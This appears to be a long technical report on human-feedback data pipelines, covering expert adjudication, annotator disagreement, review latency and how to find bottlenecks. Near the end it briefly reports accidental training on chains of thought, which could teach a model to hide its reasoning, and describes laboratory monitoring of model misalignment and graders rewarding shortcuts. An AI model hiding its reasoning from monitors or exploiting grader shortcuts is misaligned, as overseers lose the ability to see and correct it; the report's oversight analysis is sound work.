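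Models can take over some of the work in each review, such as searching for evidence and setting out the arguments. When crowd workers read DREAM's debates, their balanced accuracy on the escalated passages rose from 87.3% to 92.0%, and they agreed with each other more. The size of the gain is a little uncertain because the specialists who set the correct answers had also read model-written arguments on both sides.

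Jain and colleagues compared different kinds of help on the 280 uncertain sentences. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other kind of help produced a statistically significant gain. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did much better when the model was right but worse when it was wrong. Quotations helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

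With quotations and a majority vote, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%, two points above the unassisted result. Part of that gain probably came from practice, since the same pool of raters gave the assisted ratings later. In a round after that, unassisted people and the model together reached 90.3%. By then quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the model's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

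This has a parallel in TRAE, where experts saw the models' labels and reasons before they decided. Human involvement made less difference there than on an older dataset that experts had labeled unaided. Lee and Kim suggest that working together helped align the experts' and models' criteria. Or the models' suggestions may have swayed the experts, as happened with the crowd workers in the labeling experiment. A team could test this by hiding the suggestions on a random tenth of the escalated items.

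Letting models write the rubrics that reviewers apply is also risky. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators compared answers on 100 items and did worse with model-written rubrics than with human-written ones. A Gemini model's accuracy fell from 83% with the human-written rubrics to 54% with the model-written ones. A reviewer who must follow a bad rubric can't easily correct for it, so experts should review the rubric before they review the labels.

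Practice may do more for the supply of reviewers than a better assistant. In the DeepMind experiment, individual raters' unassisted accuracy across all sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. Some of this gain may reflect which raters came back. But it is nearly twice what quotations added on the hard cases, and a team must retain its raters to preserve it.

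## Disagreement: noise to remove or a difference to keep

When annotators disagree about an item, a team can buy more judgments, ask an expert, or leave the disagreement in the training data. More judgments help if the question has a right answer that some annotators missed. If the annotators want different things from the model, putting more judgments to a vote only decides whose wishes the model learns.

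### When a vote helps

Suppose three annotators each have a chance p of choosing the right answer, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

**accuracy of the vote = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)**

At p = 75%, each term comes to about 42%, so the vote is right 84% of the time. Five annotators would reach 90%. If p is below 50%, voting lowers accuracy. For example, three annotators who are each right 40% of the time reach the right verdict only 35% of the time.

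The gain shrinks when annotators make the same mistakes, as it did for Kohli's nine models. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) models this by letting items vary in difficulty, so that voters tend to fail on the same ones. In that model, a correlation of 0.2 between errors lowers the accuracy of the three-annotator vote from 84% to 80%, and 0.5 lowers it to 77%. If the three always make identical choices, the vote is right 75% of the time, the same as one annotator.

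Average accuracy can also hide items that mislead most people. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 75%, but a majority vote of three is right only 83% of the time, and accuracy levels off at about 90% as more votes are added. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, as votes are added, the share of wrong verdicts approaches the share of items on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

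OpenAI tried a vote of three on real preference labels in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Single labels matched its researchers' choices 72% of the time, and majority labels matched them 77% of the time. The formula predicts 81%. The gap may come from the researchers' own errors rather than from errors the labelers share, because the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If everyone errs independently and all comparisons are equally hard, these rates imply that a researcher is right about 84% of the time and a labeler about 82%. A vote of three would then be right 92% of the time but would match a researcher only 78% of the time, close to the measured 77%. This check is rough, because the 73% has a margin of four points either way and comes from a subset of the data. Still, the vote may have improved the labels by more than the five points measured.

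### A second label or a new item

The money for a second label could instead buy a first label on a new item. A rough rule from learning theory multiplies the number of items by (2p − 1)² to estimate how many perfectly labeled items would be worth as much for training. With 9,000 labels at 75% accuracy, a team can choose between:

- 9,000 items labeled once, worth about 2,250 perfect ones
- 3,000 items labeled three times, worth about 1,420 perfect ones

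Labeling new items is clearly better than relabeling old ones if new items cost nothing to produce. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also found, in experiments with images, that the best use of a fixed number of labels was to label as many items as possible once each, provided the workers' quality was above a threshold.

Repeated labels are a better use of money when items are expensive, such as rare cases that someone has to search for. Under the same rule, three labels per item are better than one once an item costs about 1.25 times as much to produce as a label. A team can lower that threshold to about half the cost of a label by buying the third label only when the first two differ, which happens on 37.5% of items at this accuracy. This gives the same majority verdicts with an average of 2.4 labels per item instead of three.

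Test sets need more labels per item because teams use them to detect small differences between models. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated the best number of raters per item for such comparisons. Accounting for each rater's habits across items raised that number from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of chatbot safety ratings.

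A team also needs some repeated labels to measure its annotators. OpenAI labeled most comparisons in its summarization project only once so that it could cover more of them, but drew 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool.

### Early agreement rates

The agreement rates in the first papers on training language models with human feedback came from such shared items. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts. Labelers and the paper's authors made the same choice 44% of the time when judging sentiment and 38% of the time when judging summaries, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In the 2020 summarization project, where labelers mostly chose between two texts, they agreed with each other 72% of the time.

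*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data. A separate group of labelers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed more often, at 77.3%. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, which is weak evidence of how often the crowd workers agreed with one another.

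These rates depend heavily on what people are comparing. In the 2020 project, labelers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgments on each of 1,752 pairs of answers and found 67% agreement overall, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that people agreed more when the research systems they compared were very different. Agreement can therefore fall as models improve and their answers become harder to tell apart, even if the annotators are no less skilled.

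We also can't tell from an agreement rate whether disagreements are mistakes. Annotators would agree 72.6% of the time if every question had a right answer and each annotator found it 84% of the time. They would agree just as often if no question had a right answer and 84% of people preferred one option. A vote of three raises accuracy to 93% in the first case, but in the second it mostly removes the preferences of the other 16%.

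### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

A recent study of mental-health advice gives the best evidence that experts can disagree for reasons other than error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models on eight five-point scales, such as correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

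Their agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from the responses themselves, was between 0.087 and 0.295 on the eight scales, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it only to between 0.223 and 0.556.

Jafari and colleagues report the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm, although disagreement on hallucinations was slightly higher in their data. Ratings deviated by an average of 0.602 points on responses about hallucinations, 0.598 on suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, against 0.461 on ADHD, the topic with the least disagreement. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. The low correlations probably reflect how similar the responses were as well as how much the psychiatrists differed.

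Agreement was lowest on the boundaries scale, which rated how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another gave a 4. Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

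In the interviews, the psychiatrists also showed broader differences in outlook. One looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and the strict one cared most about the user's cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that more calibration would not settle such differences. This is only partly convincing for the boundaries scale, where a rule such as "the response must say that it is an AI" would probably have brought the scores together. But whoever wrote the rule would be choosing one psychiatrist's standard over another's, and a team should make that choice deliberately instead of averaging a 4 and a 2 into a 3 that matches neither standard.

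The panel had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. The study shows that principled disagreement can happen among experts, but not how common it is. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know how often their ratings would have changed if they had rated the same response again.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

An annotator's disagreement with others means little if the annotator would give a different answer tomorrow. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a team should find out whether annotators have an opinion before deciding how to combine their opinions. They suggest giving the same person the same item at another time, with different wording or in a different order, and comparing the answers. They also suggest checking whether a person's answers to related items are consistent.

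They looked for contradictions in two existing datasets and sorted responses into four types.

| Type of response | Example or sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Opinion formed on the spot | One person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and 54 | Improve the question and use the answer cautiously |
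| Measurement failure | One person rated a reply that merely repeated the prompt 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Real preference | Answers stay similar over time and across wordings | Train on it |

Of 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange very different scores, they classed 57% as missing opinions and 32% as opinions formed on the spot. These shares apply only to contradictory ratings. The method also can't detect annotators who each interpret the question consistently but differently from one another. If one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "comforting", both may pass every test.

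On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings by 100 people, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed results, the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators differed by 13.2 points out of 100, so removing one half would move the overall average by about half that. The paper's summary instead reports a shift of over 13 points from filtering.

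Annotators who were more consistent rated prompts as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data toward permissiveness. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strictness. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of annotators matters a lot, but it doesn't show which verdicts are better.

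Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether such filtering improves a reward model is an open question. In 2020, OpenAI found that leaving out workers with low agreement did not help its reward models, which is a reason for caution. However, that filter removed workers who disagreed with others, not those whose own judgments were inconsistent.

### Three roles for annotators

Even when opinions are stable, the right way to combine them depends on why the team asked for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn facts or what a community thinks. In the authority role, they have a right to decide because they represent the public.

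| Role | Whom to recruit | How to handle disagreement | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Take a vote, which designers may overrule | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Take a vote | Is this dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample | Keep the share who hold each view | Is this phrase offensive? |
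| Authority | A random, representative sample | Use a fair procedure, often majority rule | Should the model take a side in a political controversy? |

The extension role gives a lot of power to a few designers, which invites charges of elitism and paternalism. The InstructGPT paper says openly that the model was aligned partly to the preferences of OpenAI's researchers. The role does make clear who is responsible for the result. In practice, though, designers may not share one standard for annotators to copy. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of summary comparisons.

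Annotators' votes are evidence about a question only if it has an answer that doesn't depend on those votes. If it has no such answer, voting makes a choice look like a discovery. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues, "There's no blood test for a good response." Votes can still be evidence about a community's views, since the share of people who hold a view is a fact, but that share doesn't settle what the model should do.

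It is hard to treat paid annotators as having authority when nobody elected them and the company chooses the questions, writes the instructions and can discard the answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* replies that governments also create independent agencies and then agree to be bound by them. A company could do the same, but it would have to accept verdicts it disliked. Even with a representative panel, the same minority could lose on every item under majority rule.

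In the standard reward model, the gap between two answers' scores can reflect how much people disagree. If two-thirds of people prefer answer A to answer B and the model trains on that share, A's score settles about 0.69 points above B's. A 51–49 split would produce a lead of just 0.04, so the scores would barely push the language model toward either answer. If the reward model instead trains only on the majority verdict, training keeps increasing A's lead.

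This preserves how divided people were but not which people preferred which answer, because each answer still gets a single score. A method called jury learning keeps that information by predicting each annotator's judgment separately. The developer then chooses which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions.

A single item can involve several roles. In the earlier ibuprofen example, the risk of the drug combination is a question of medical fact, so the pharmacist should decide it. How much clarity to give up for a minor warning is partly a matter of values. Asking the two questions separately lets the team use a different rule for each. It also avoids the contradiction, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* warns about, of recruiting a representative panel and then removing the members who disagree with the designers.

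### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A team can usually find out why its annotators disagree by changing one thing at a time. The costs below assume 100 disputed items, three annotators per item, $10 per label and $60 per item for an expert's time. The number of items each step settles is invented.

1. **Ask again.** Mix the disputed items with 20 easy ones that have known answers, and give them to the same annotators a week or two later. This costs $3,600. Annotators who miss the easy items are probably careless. If they get those right but reverse themselves on disputed items, they may have no settled view, and the team can drop those items or allow a tie. Suppose 90 items remain.
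2. **Clarify the rule.** Ask each annotator for a one-sentence reason, rewrite any rule that people read differently, and give the items to three new annotators for $2,700. If they agree, the instructions were unclear. Suppose 50 items remain.
3. **Supply the facts.** Have an expert write down the relevant evidence for each item without giving a verdict, for $3,000, and collect new judgments for $1,500. If people now agree, the facts were hard. Suppose 30 items remain.
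4. **Look for different values.** People who apply the same rule to the same facts and still give stable, conflicting answers probably want different things.

The whole exercise costs $10,800, or about 8% of the invented $142,500 project.

Before rewriting a rule, the team should check whether one annotator is simply stricter than another. Suppose one marks 30% of answers as harmful, another marks 10%, and they disagree on 24%. That difference in rates alone accounts for 20 percentage points of the disagreement, and the other four concern which answers are harmful. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applied this calculation to model raters and found that unequal rates accounted for 38 of 40 points of disagreement. Adjusting the cut-offs removed much of the disagreement, but one adjustment left the typical rater catching only 42% of real cases,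 so the team should check accuracy as well as agreement.

Group discussion is a poor substitute for these steps because agreement reached through discussion isn't independent. OpenAI's researchers reached about 95% agreement on summaries they had discussed with each other. Asking people to judge similar new items privately afterwards would help show whether a discussion had corrected a mistake.

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
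|---|---|---|
| Careless work | Retrain or replace the annotator and relabel their items | $10 per label, plus training for a replacement |
| Unclear instructions | Rewrite the rule and relabel the items it affects | Designers' time and $30 per item |
| Hard facts | Provide sources or send the item to an expert | About $60 per item |
| Different values | Decide whose judgment should count, then recruit those people | Finding and training more annotators |

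*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows that with a fixed group of raters, some error remains however many examples each one labels. In theory, the best use of a budget is to get each label from a different rater.

That is unrealistic for skilled work, because the team would have to pay to train every new rater. It would be cheaper to ask a large, varied group the value questions that need no special knowledge, and keep the trained annotators for everything else.

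## Review latency: what waiting costs

Finding out why annotators disagree cost $10,800 in the earlier example. It also takes weeks, because the team has to wait a week or two before asking the same people again. That time isn't billed, but it is part of review latency, the wait before a usable judgment reaches training.

### Where the days go

| Part of the delay | What happens | Effect of hiring more annotators |
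|---|---|---|
| Contracting and scheduling | Buyer and vendor agree on terms, and the vendor books people | None, or longer if specialists are scarce |
| Calibration | Annotators label trial batches and designers fix the rules | Longer, with more people to train |
| Labeling | Annotators make the first judgments | Shorter, almost in proportion |
| Queueing for review | Finished labels wait for a reviewer | Longer |
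| Rework | Annotators redo rejected items and reviewers check them again | Shorter for the redoing, not for the checking |
| Loading into training | Engineers check the format and retrain the reward model | None |

In the medical project described at the start of this report, labeling took 5 of 46 working days. Doubling the number of annotators would have saved at most two and a half days.

### A six-week contract

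A laboratory that buys preference data starts waiting before anyone labels anything. According to Lambert, vendors are short of people and favor large or famous customers, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Buyers have to reserve specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and can't easily move the booking, even if they realize it would be better to collect the data later from a newer model.

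Lambert's example is a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers a batch every week for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If the vendor delivers at an even pace, each batch costs about $83,000, so discarding half of the first two batches wastes a full week's spending. The weekly schedule also adds delay, since a label finished at a random moment waits three and a half days on average before the vendor delivers it.

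The buyer has to be ready for the data when it arrives. Lambert warns that data often goes stale if it doesn't fit into an existing training pipeline. A team doing this for the first time may see no improvement by the last weeks and still have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Buying hand-written answers is less urgent because they don't depend on what the current model writes.

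### When reviewers can't keep up

Suppose six reviewers each check 40 items a day, or 240 in total, while annotators finish 300. The queue grows by 60 items a day, so after 20 working days, 1,200 items are waiting.

**wait for a new item = items in the queue / items reviewed per day = 1,200 / 240 = 5 days**

The team could have made different choices at the start:

| Choice | Items labeled per day | Items reviewed per day | Queue after 20 days | Wait for a new item |
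|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 240 | 1,200 | 5 days |
| 20% more annotators | 360 | 240 | 2,400 | 10 days |
| One more reviewer | 300 | 280 | 400 | 1.4 days |
| Two more reviewers | 300 | 320 | 0 | Under a day |
| Less labeling | 240 | 240 | 0 | Under a day |

Adding annotators doubles the wait but gets no more items through review in those 20 days. Labeling 1,200 fewer items gets the same number through and saves $36,000, at three $10 labels per item. The team gives up those 1,200 items, which would have come out of the queue in the following week, but that may be a good trade if it needs the data by day 20.

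Preventing a queue is much easier than clearing one. If the team adds two reviewers only after the 20 days, it reviews only 20 more items a day than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another 60 working days.

Eight reviewers would still fall behind at times if the work arrived unevenly. If a vendor delivered the week's 1,500 items on Monday morning, the last of them would wait until Friday.

### Hours of labeling, five rounds of review

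Rejected labels go through the process again. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues asked crowd workers whether one text was factually consistent with another. Three labels on each of 400 examples cost $572, including two small pilots. The workers finished within a few hours.

The researchers then read every submission by hand. They rejected work that lacked a meaningful explanation or was obviously copied, and returned those examples to the pool. Getting 1,200 acceptable labels took about five rounds, in which they rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions (49.2%).

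If reviewers reject the same share r in each round, the number of labels still missing after k rounds is

**missing labels = labels needed × r^k**

At a rejection rate of 49.2%, 590 of the 1,200 labels would still be missing after one round and about 35 after five. At a rate of 10%, only 12 would be missing after two rounds. Nahum and colleagues describe the review time as significant but give no figure. If each round of review took two days, the last labels would arrive after ten working days, and even instant labeling would hardly change that.

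All this checking didn't produce good labels. Pairs of workers agreed only 60.5% of the time, barely above chance, so the review seems to have removed careless submissions but left many wrong answers. Nahum and colleagues deliberately used workers with minimal screening. A qualification test would have taken time at the start but probably saved some of the rounds.

### Why old judgments lose value

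A judgment about two answers stays correct over time, but it becomes less useful if the model stops writing answers like them. In the ibuprofen example, annotators compared an answer that had a safety warning with one that didn't. If the model has learned to include the warning by the time their judgment arrives, the comparison teaches it little. The team may by then need to know whether the warnings are too long.

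Reward models have the same problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model learns from the starting model's answers, but the model it scores moves further from that starting point during training, so its scores become unreliable. The paper proposes retraining the reward model at intervals on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current model would be likely to write. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks, but it works only if the team knows how likely the original model was to write each answer.

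Fresh comparisons can be much more useful than old ones. In work at Google DeepMind, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested several schedules for collecting comparisons on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. One method collected every comparison from the starting model before training began. Another updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, and chose pairs of answers for which the reward model's prediction was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the second method matched the first method's result with 200,000.

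This tenfold gain comes partly from speed and partly from a better choice of pairs. The annotators were simulated by a larger model, trained on real human feedback, that answered immediately. With people, 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 would take about 313 rounds, each of which has to finish before the next can start. That is 39 eight-hour days at an hour per round, or over 14 months at a working day per round. A large workforce could collect the 200,000 comparisons the older method needs in parallel, so a team with slow review might get its model sooner by buying ten times as many labels.

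Judgments on another model's answers are an extreme case of off-policy data. *CroCo* (2026) tested preference training in several languages and found that comparisons of EuroLLM-9B's own answers improved the model in 10 of 14 settings. With answers from a different model, aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often absent. An older version of the same model should differ less from the current one than a different model does, so a few weeks' delay probably does less damage.

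Researchers can measure the effect of age more precisely when a grader provides the scores, by using one batch of attempts for many training updates. The results conflict:

- *BAPO* (2025) found that training with GRPO became more unstable as the data got older.
- In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16.
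- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used attempts up to 32 updates old and found no measurable loss with "clipping", which limits how far old attempts can move the model. Without it, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 6.3 points.
- A new method in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) kept accuracy between 46.3% and 46.6% as the delay grew from 8 to 128 updates.

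The loss evidently depends on the training method, and a good method can remove most of it when delays are short. But delays from human review are much longer. If a training run makes an update every ten minutes, a delay of 128 updates lasts less than a day, while a three-week wait spans about 3,000 updates. The last two experiments also used small models (roughly one to two billion parameters), so they are weak evidence about what a laboratory loses when its labels arrive a month late.

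### When a grader scores every attempt at once

An automated grader removes the wait for human judgment in the inner loop of training, but a person still has to notice when the grader is wrong. The important delay is then the time a faulty grader runs before anyone notices.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives dates for one such fault. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favored metaphors about goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, staff found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but the increase didn't look especially alarming. They didn't connect it to the Nerdy personality until after GPT-5.4, and they retired the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first measurement.

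When OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its fine-tuning data contained many of these mentions. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them. The habit was harmless, but the case shows that detecting a symptom early doesn't help much if nobody looks for its cause.

Other faults produce no symptoms users would notice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, to the reward function. Rewarding this reasoning directly could teach a model to hide what it is doing. The error affected three models, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos, before Anthropic reported it. OpenAI made a similar mistake and discovered it by building an automatic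 detector and scanning past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Regular audits limit how long a fault can go unnoticed, provided a reader can spot it. The Avalon-M1 team read records of its model's attempts every one to three days, so such a fault would run for about three days at most. Suppose a training run uses $100,000 of computing a day and spends 5% of it on faulty tasks. Over three days, that wastes $15,000. But if the fault has changed the model's behavior and the team has to go back to a copy saved before the fault began, it loses all three days of computing, or $300,000.

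### From an automatic flag to a human decision

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces worrying activity. If the alert has the highest priority, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Once they decide to stop a job, the system in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts the model's output within 35 seconds. Nearly all of the allotted hour is therefore for detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

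The 30-minute figures are targets, and OpenAI's post doesn't report how often staff meet them. The targets also apply to security problems such as unauthorized access and data theft, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly a laboratory catches a grader that rewards shortcuts. Published measurements of that are hard to find.

Fast detection also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response. These layers can spare people from investigating every flag.

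### Putting a price on delay

Waiting for review can leave staff or machines idle, make labels stale, and postpone a release. A team rarely faces all of these in full. If training stops until the labels arrive, the labels stay fresh because the model doesn't change, but people and machines may sit idle. Continuing to train keeps them busy, but the labels lose value in the meantime.

The figures below are invented and price the five-day wait in the queue example, which had 6,000 items in all.

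| Cost | Training waits | Training continues |
|---|---|---|
| Idle staff, $1,500 a day | $7,500 | $0 |
| Unused computing, $2,000 a day | $10,000 | $0 |
| Later release, $1,000 a day | $5,000 | $0 |
| Relabeling 10% of items at $30 each | $0 | $18,000 |
| Total | $22,500 | $18,000 |

Two more reviewers would have prevented the delay, and most of their pay would not have been an added cost, because somebody has to review those 1,200 items anyway. Six reviewers need 25 days for all 6,000 items, or 150 days of paid work. Eight reviewers finish in 20 days, or 160 days of paid work. At $480 per reviewer per day, the difference is $4,800. Training the two newcomers might cost another $4,000, bringing the total to $8,800, or $1,760 for each of the five days saved. Hiring them is worthwhile if a day of delay costs more than that, and here it costs at least $3,600.

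The result depends most on the costs of idle computing and a later release, both of which are easy to overestimate. Reserved computing is wasted only if no other job can use it, and late labels postpone a release only if nothing else is delaying it. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to improve security and monitoring. Labels for those runs could have arrived two weeks late without delaying anything.

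## Testing which stage is the bottleneck

Late or expensive labels matter only if they limit the quality of the finished model. A team can find the stage that limits it in two steps. It first traces a sample of the model's errors back through the pipeline, which is cheap and gives a short list of possible bottlenecks. It then spends the same extra sum on one stage at a time and measures how much the trained model improves.

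### Tracing errors back to a stage

Suppose the model from the medical example tells a patient that ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets and leaves out the warning. Someone looks up the training items most like that conversation and answers these questions in order, stopping at the first "no".

| Question | Stage to blame if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|
| Did the written rules cover this case correctly? | Task design |
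| Did most annotators apply the rules? | Labeling |
| Did an expert see the doubtful items and get them right? | Expert adjudication |
| Did the right judgment survive the vote or average? | Disagreement resolution |
| Did it reach training in time? | Review latency |

If every answer is "yes", the cause is probably the model or the training method, and more human work may not help. Here the guideline has no rule about missing warnings, so the error comes from task design. The pharmacist could have caught it too, but a rule would have prevented it on every similar item.

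With this method, teams tend to attribute too many errors to task design, because in hindsight they can write a rule against almost any error. To guard against this, the team can write the missing rule, give it to two people who haven't seen the case, and attribute the error to task design only if they then judge similar items correctly.

Having two people each trace the same 100 errors costs $4,000 if each person spends 20 minutes per error and is paid $60 an hour. If they attribute 40 of the 100 to one stage, its true share is probably between 30 and 50%. Distinguishing a stage that causes 40% of errors from one that causes 30% takes at least 265 errors, so tracing works well for finding a dominant cause but poorly for ranking close ones.

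OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks are the best public examples. In one task from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", but the description didn't give that name, so many valid fixes failed. In another task, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one. In both cases, the model appears to be at fault unless someone reads the tests.

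Reviewers who trace the same errors don't always agree on the cause. In the later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers' view of what was wrong with a task overlapped with that of OpenAI's agents in 74% of the cases the agents had categorized. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole benchmark, found 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable, while OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lenient that unfinished work could pass.

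Cen and colleagues used a simpler version of this method before they built CHAI, their video-captioning project. They sorted caption errors in eight existing datasets by cause. They attributed imprecise terms, missing information and subjective language to a lack of clear rules. They attributed poor writing, invented details and inaccurate details to a lack of checking. Imprecise terms, missing information and inaccurate details were common in all eight datasets, which suggested that both the rules and the checking needed work. But they looked at only a little over 20 captions per dataset, and an error found in three of 20 captions could have a true rate anywhere from 3 to 38%.

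### Spending the same sum on one stage at a time

Tracing shows how many errors a stage could have prevented but not what preventing them would cost. The equal-spending test measures that directly:

1. Keep the starting model, the training method and the test set the same throughout.
2. Retrain on the existing data several times, to see how much results vary by chance.
3. Spend the same sum on one stage, and repeat this separately for each of the others.
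4. Retrain on each version of the data, as many times as in step 2.
5. Compare each gain with the money spent and the weeks added.

If a full training run costs too much, the team can retrain a smaller model or only the reward model, but the ranking may change at full scale.

The table applies the test to the earlier $142,500 project, with invented gains.

| Where $10,000 goes | What it buys | Gain in accuracy | Weeks added | Gain per week |
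|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task design | A pilot, new rules and some relabeling | **2.0 points** | 4 | 0.5 |
| Labeling | About 180 more accepted items | 0.4 points | 0.5 | **0.8** |
| Expert adjudication | 167 more expert checks | 1.2 points | 3 | 0.4 |
| Disagreement resolution | 1,000 more labels on items that split the annotators | 0.3 points | 1 | 0.3 |
| Review latency | About 20 more days of a reviewer's time | 0.2 points | −1 | saves time |

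Task design gives the largest gain per dollar, but labeling gives the largest gain per week. If the training run starts in ten days, the new rules would come too late to help.

*Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) shows why the training method has to stay fixed. The project updated an image classifier by changing the training method, the labels, the number of labels and the underlying model one after another. With the old labels, the new training method scored 62.7%, slightly below the original model's 63.6%. With the renewed data, the score was 6.6 points above the original, so the new method could not have been responsible for the gain. But the project replaced the labels and the sample of images in the same step, so the results don't separate their effects.

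### How many runs and test items

Training the same model twice gives slightly different results. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, a team needs roughly

**runs per version = 16 × (standard deviation between runs / gain)²**

If results vary by 0.4 points, four runs of each version can detect a gain of 0.8 points, but detecting a gain of 0.4 points takes 16 runs of each. The variation is often larger with little data. In the image project, models trained on 703 labels averaged 61.2% but ranged from 58.5 to 63.6%. Doubling the labels raised the average to 65.0%. If the team had trained only one model on the smaller set, the apparent gain could have been from 1.4 to 6.5 points.

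The test set also has to be large enough:

**test items = 8 × share of items on which only one of the two models is right / gain²**

If that share is 10%, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 2,000 test items, while detecting a gain of 0.4 points takes 50,000. A small project can't measure gains that small, so it has to spend enough on each stage it tests to produce a measurable gain. Testing all five stages at $10,000 each would cost 35% of the project's budget. It makes more sense to test only the two stages that tracing points to, and to keep the resulting data.

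Testing stages separately also misses interactions. In the invented example, better rules add 2.0 points and more labels add 0.4. If doing both adds 3.2 points instead of 2.4, the new labels add 1.2 points under the new rules, three times as much as under the old ones. A team that tested only one stage at a time would undervalue labeling. The team can also test a version with both changes, but detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs as detecting a simple gain of the same size.

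### Why agreement is a poor measure of success

Measuring agreement between annotators costs much less than measuring a trained model, but it can't replace testing the model, because annotators can agree on bad labels. If they all followed the rule "always choose the longer answer", they would agree almost perfectly and the model would be bad. In the medical example, the annotators already agreed on the comparisons they got wrong.

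The trained model's accuracy is a better measure if the answer key is fair to every version. If the team wrote the key under the old rules, the model trained under the new ones will lose points for following them. The safest approach is to have experts who worked on none of the versions compare the models' outputs without knowing which model produced them. They should judge by what the team wants from the finished model, not by either guideline.

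### The base case with cheaper labels or clearer instructions

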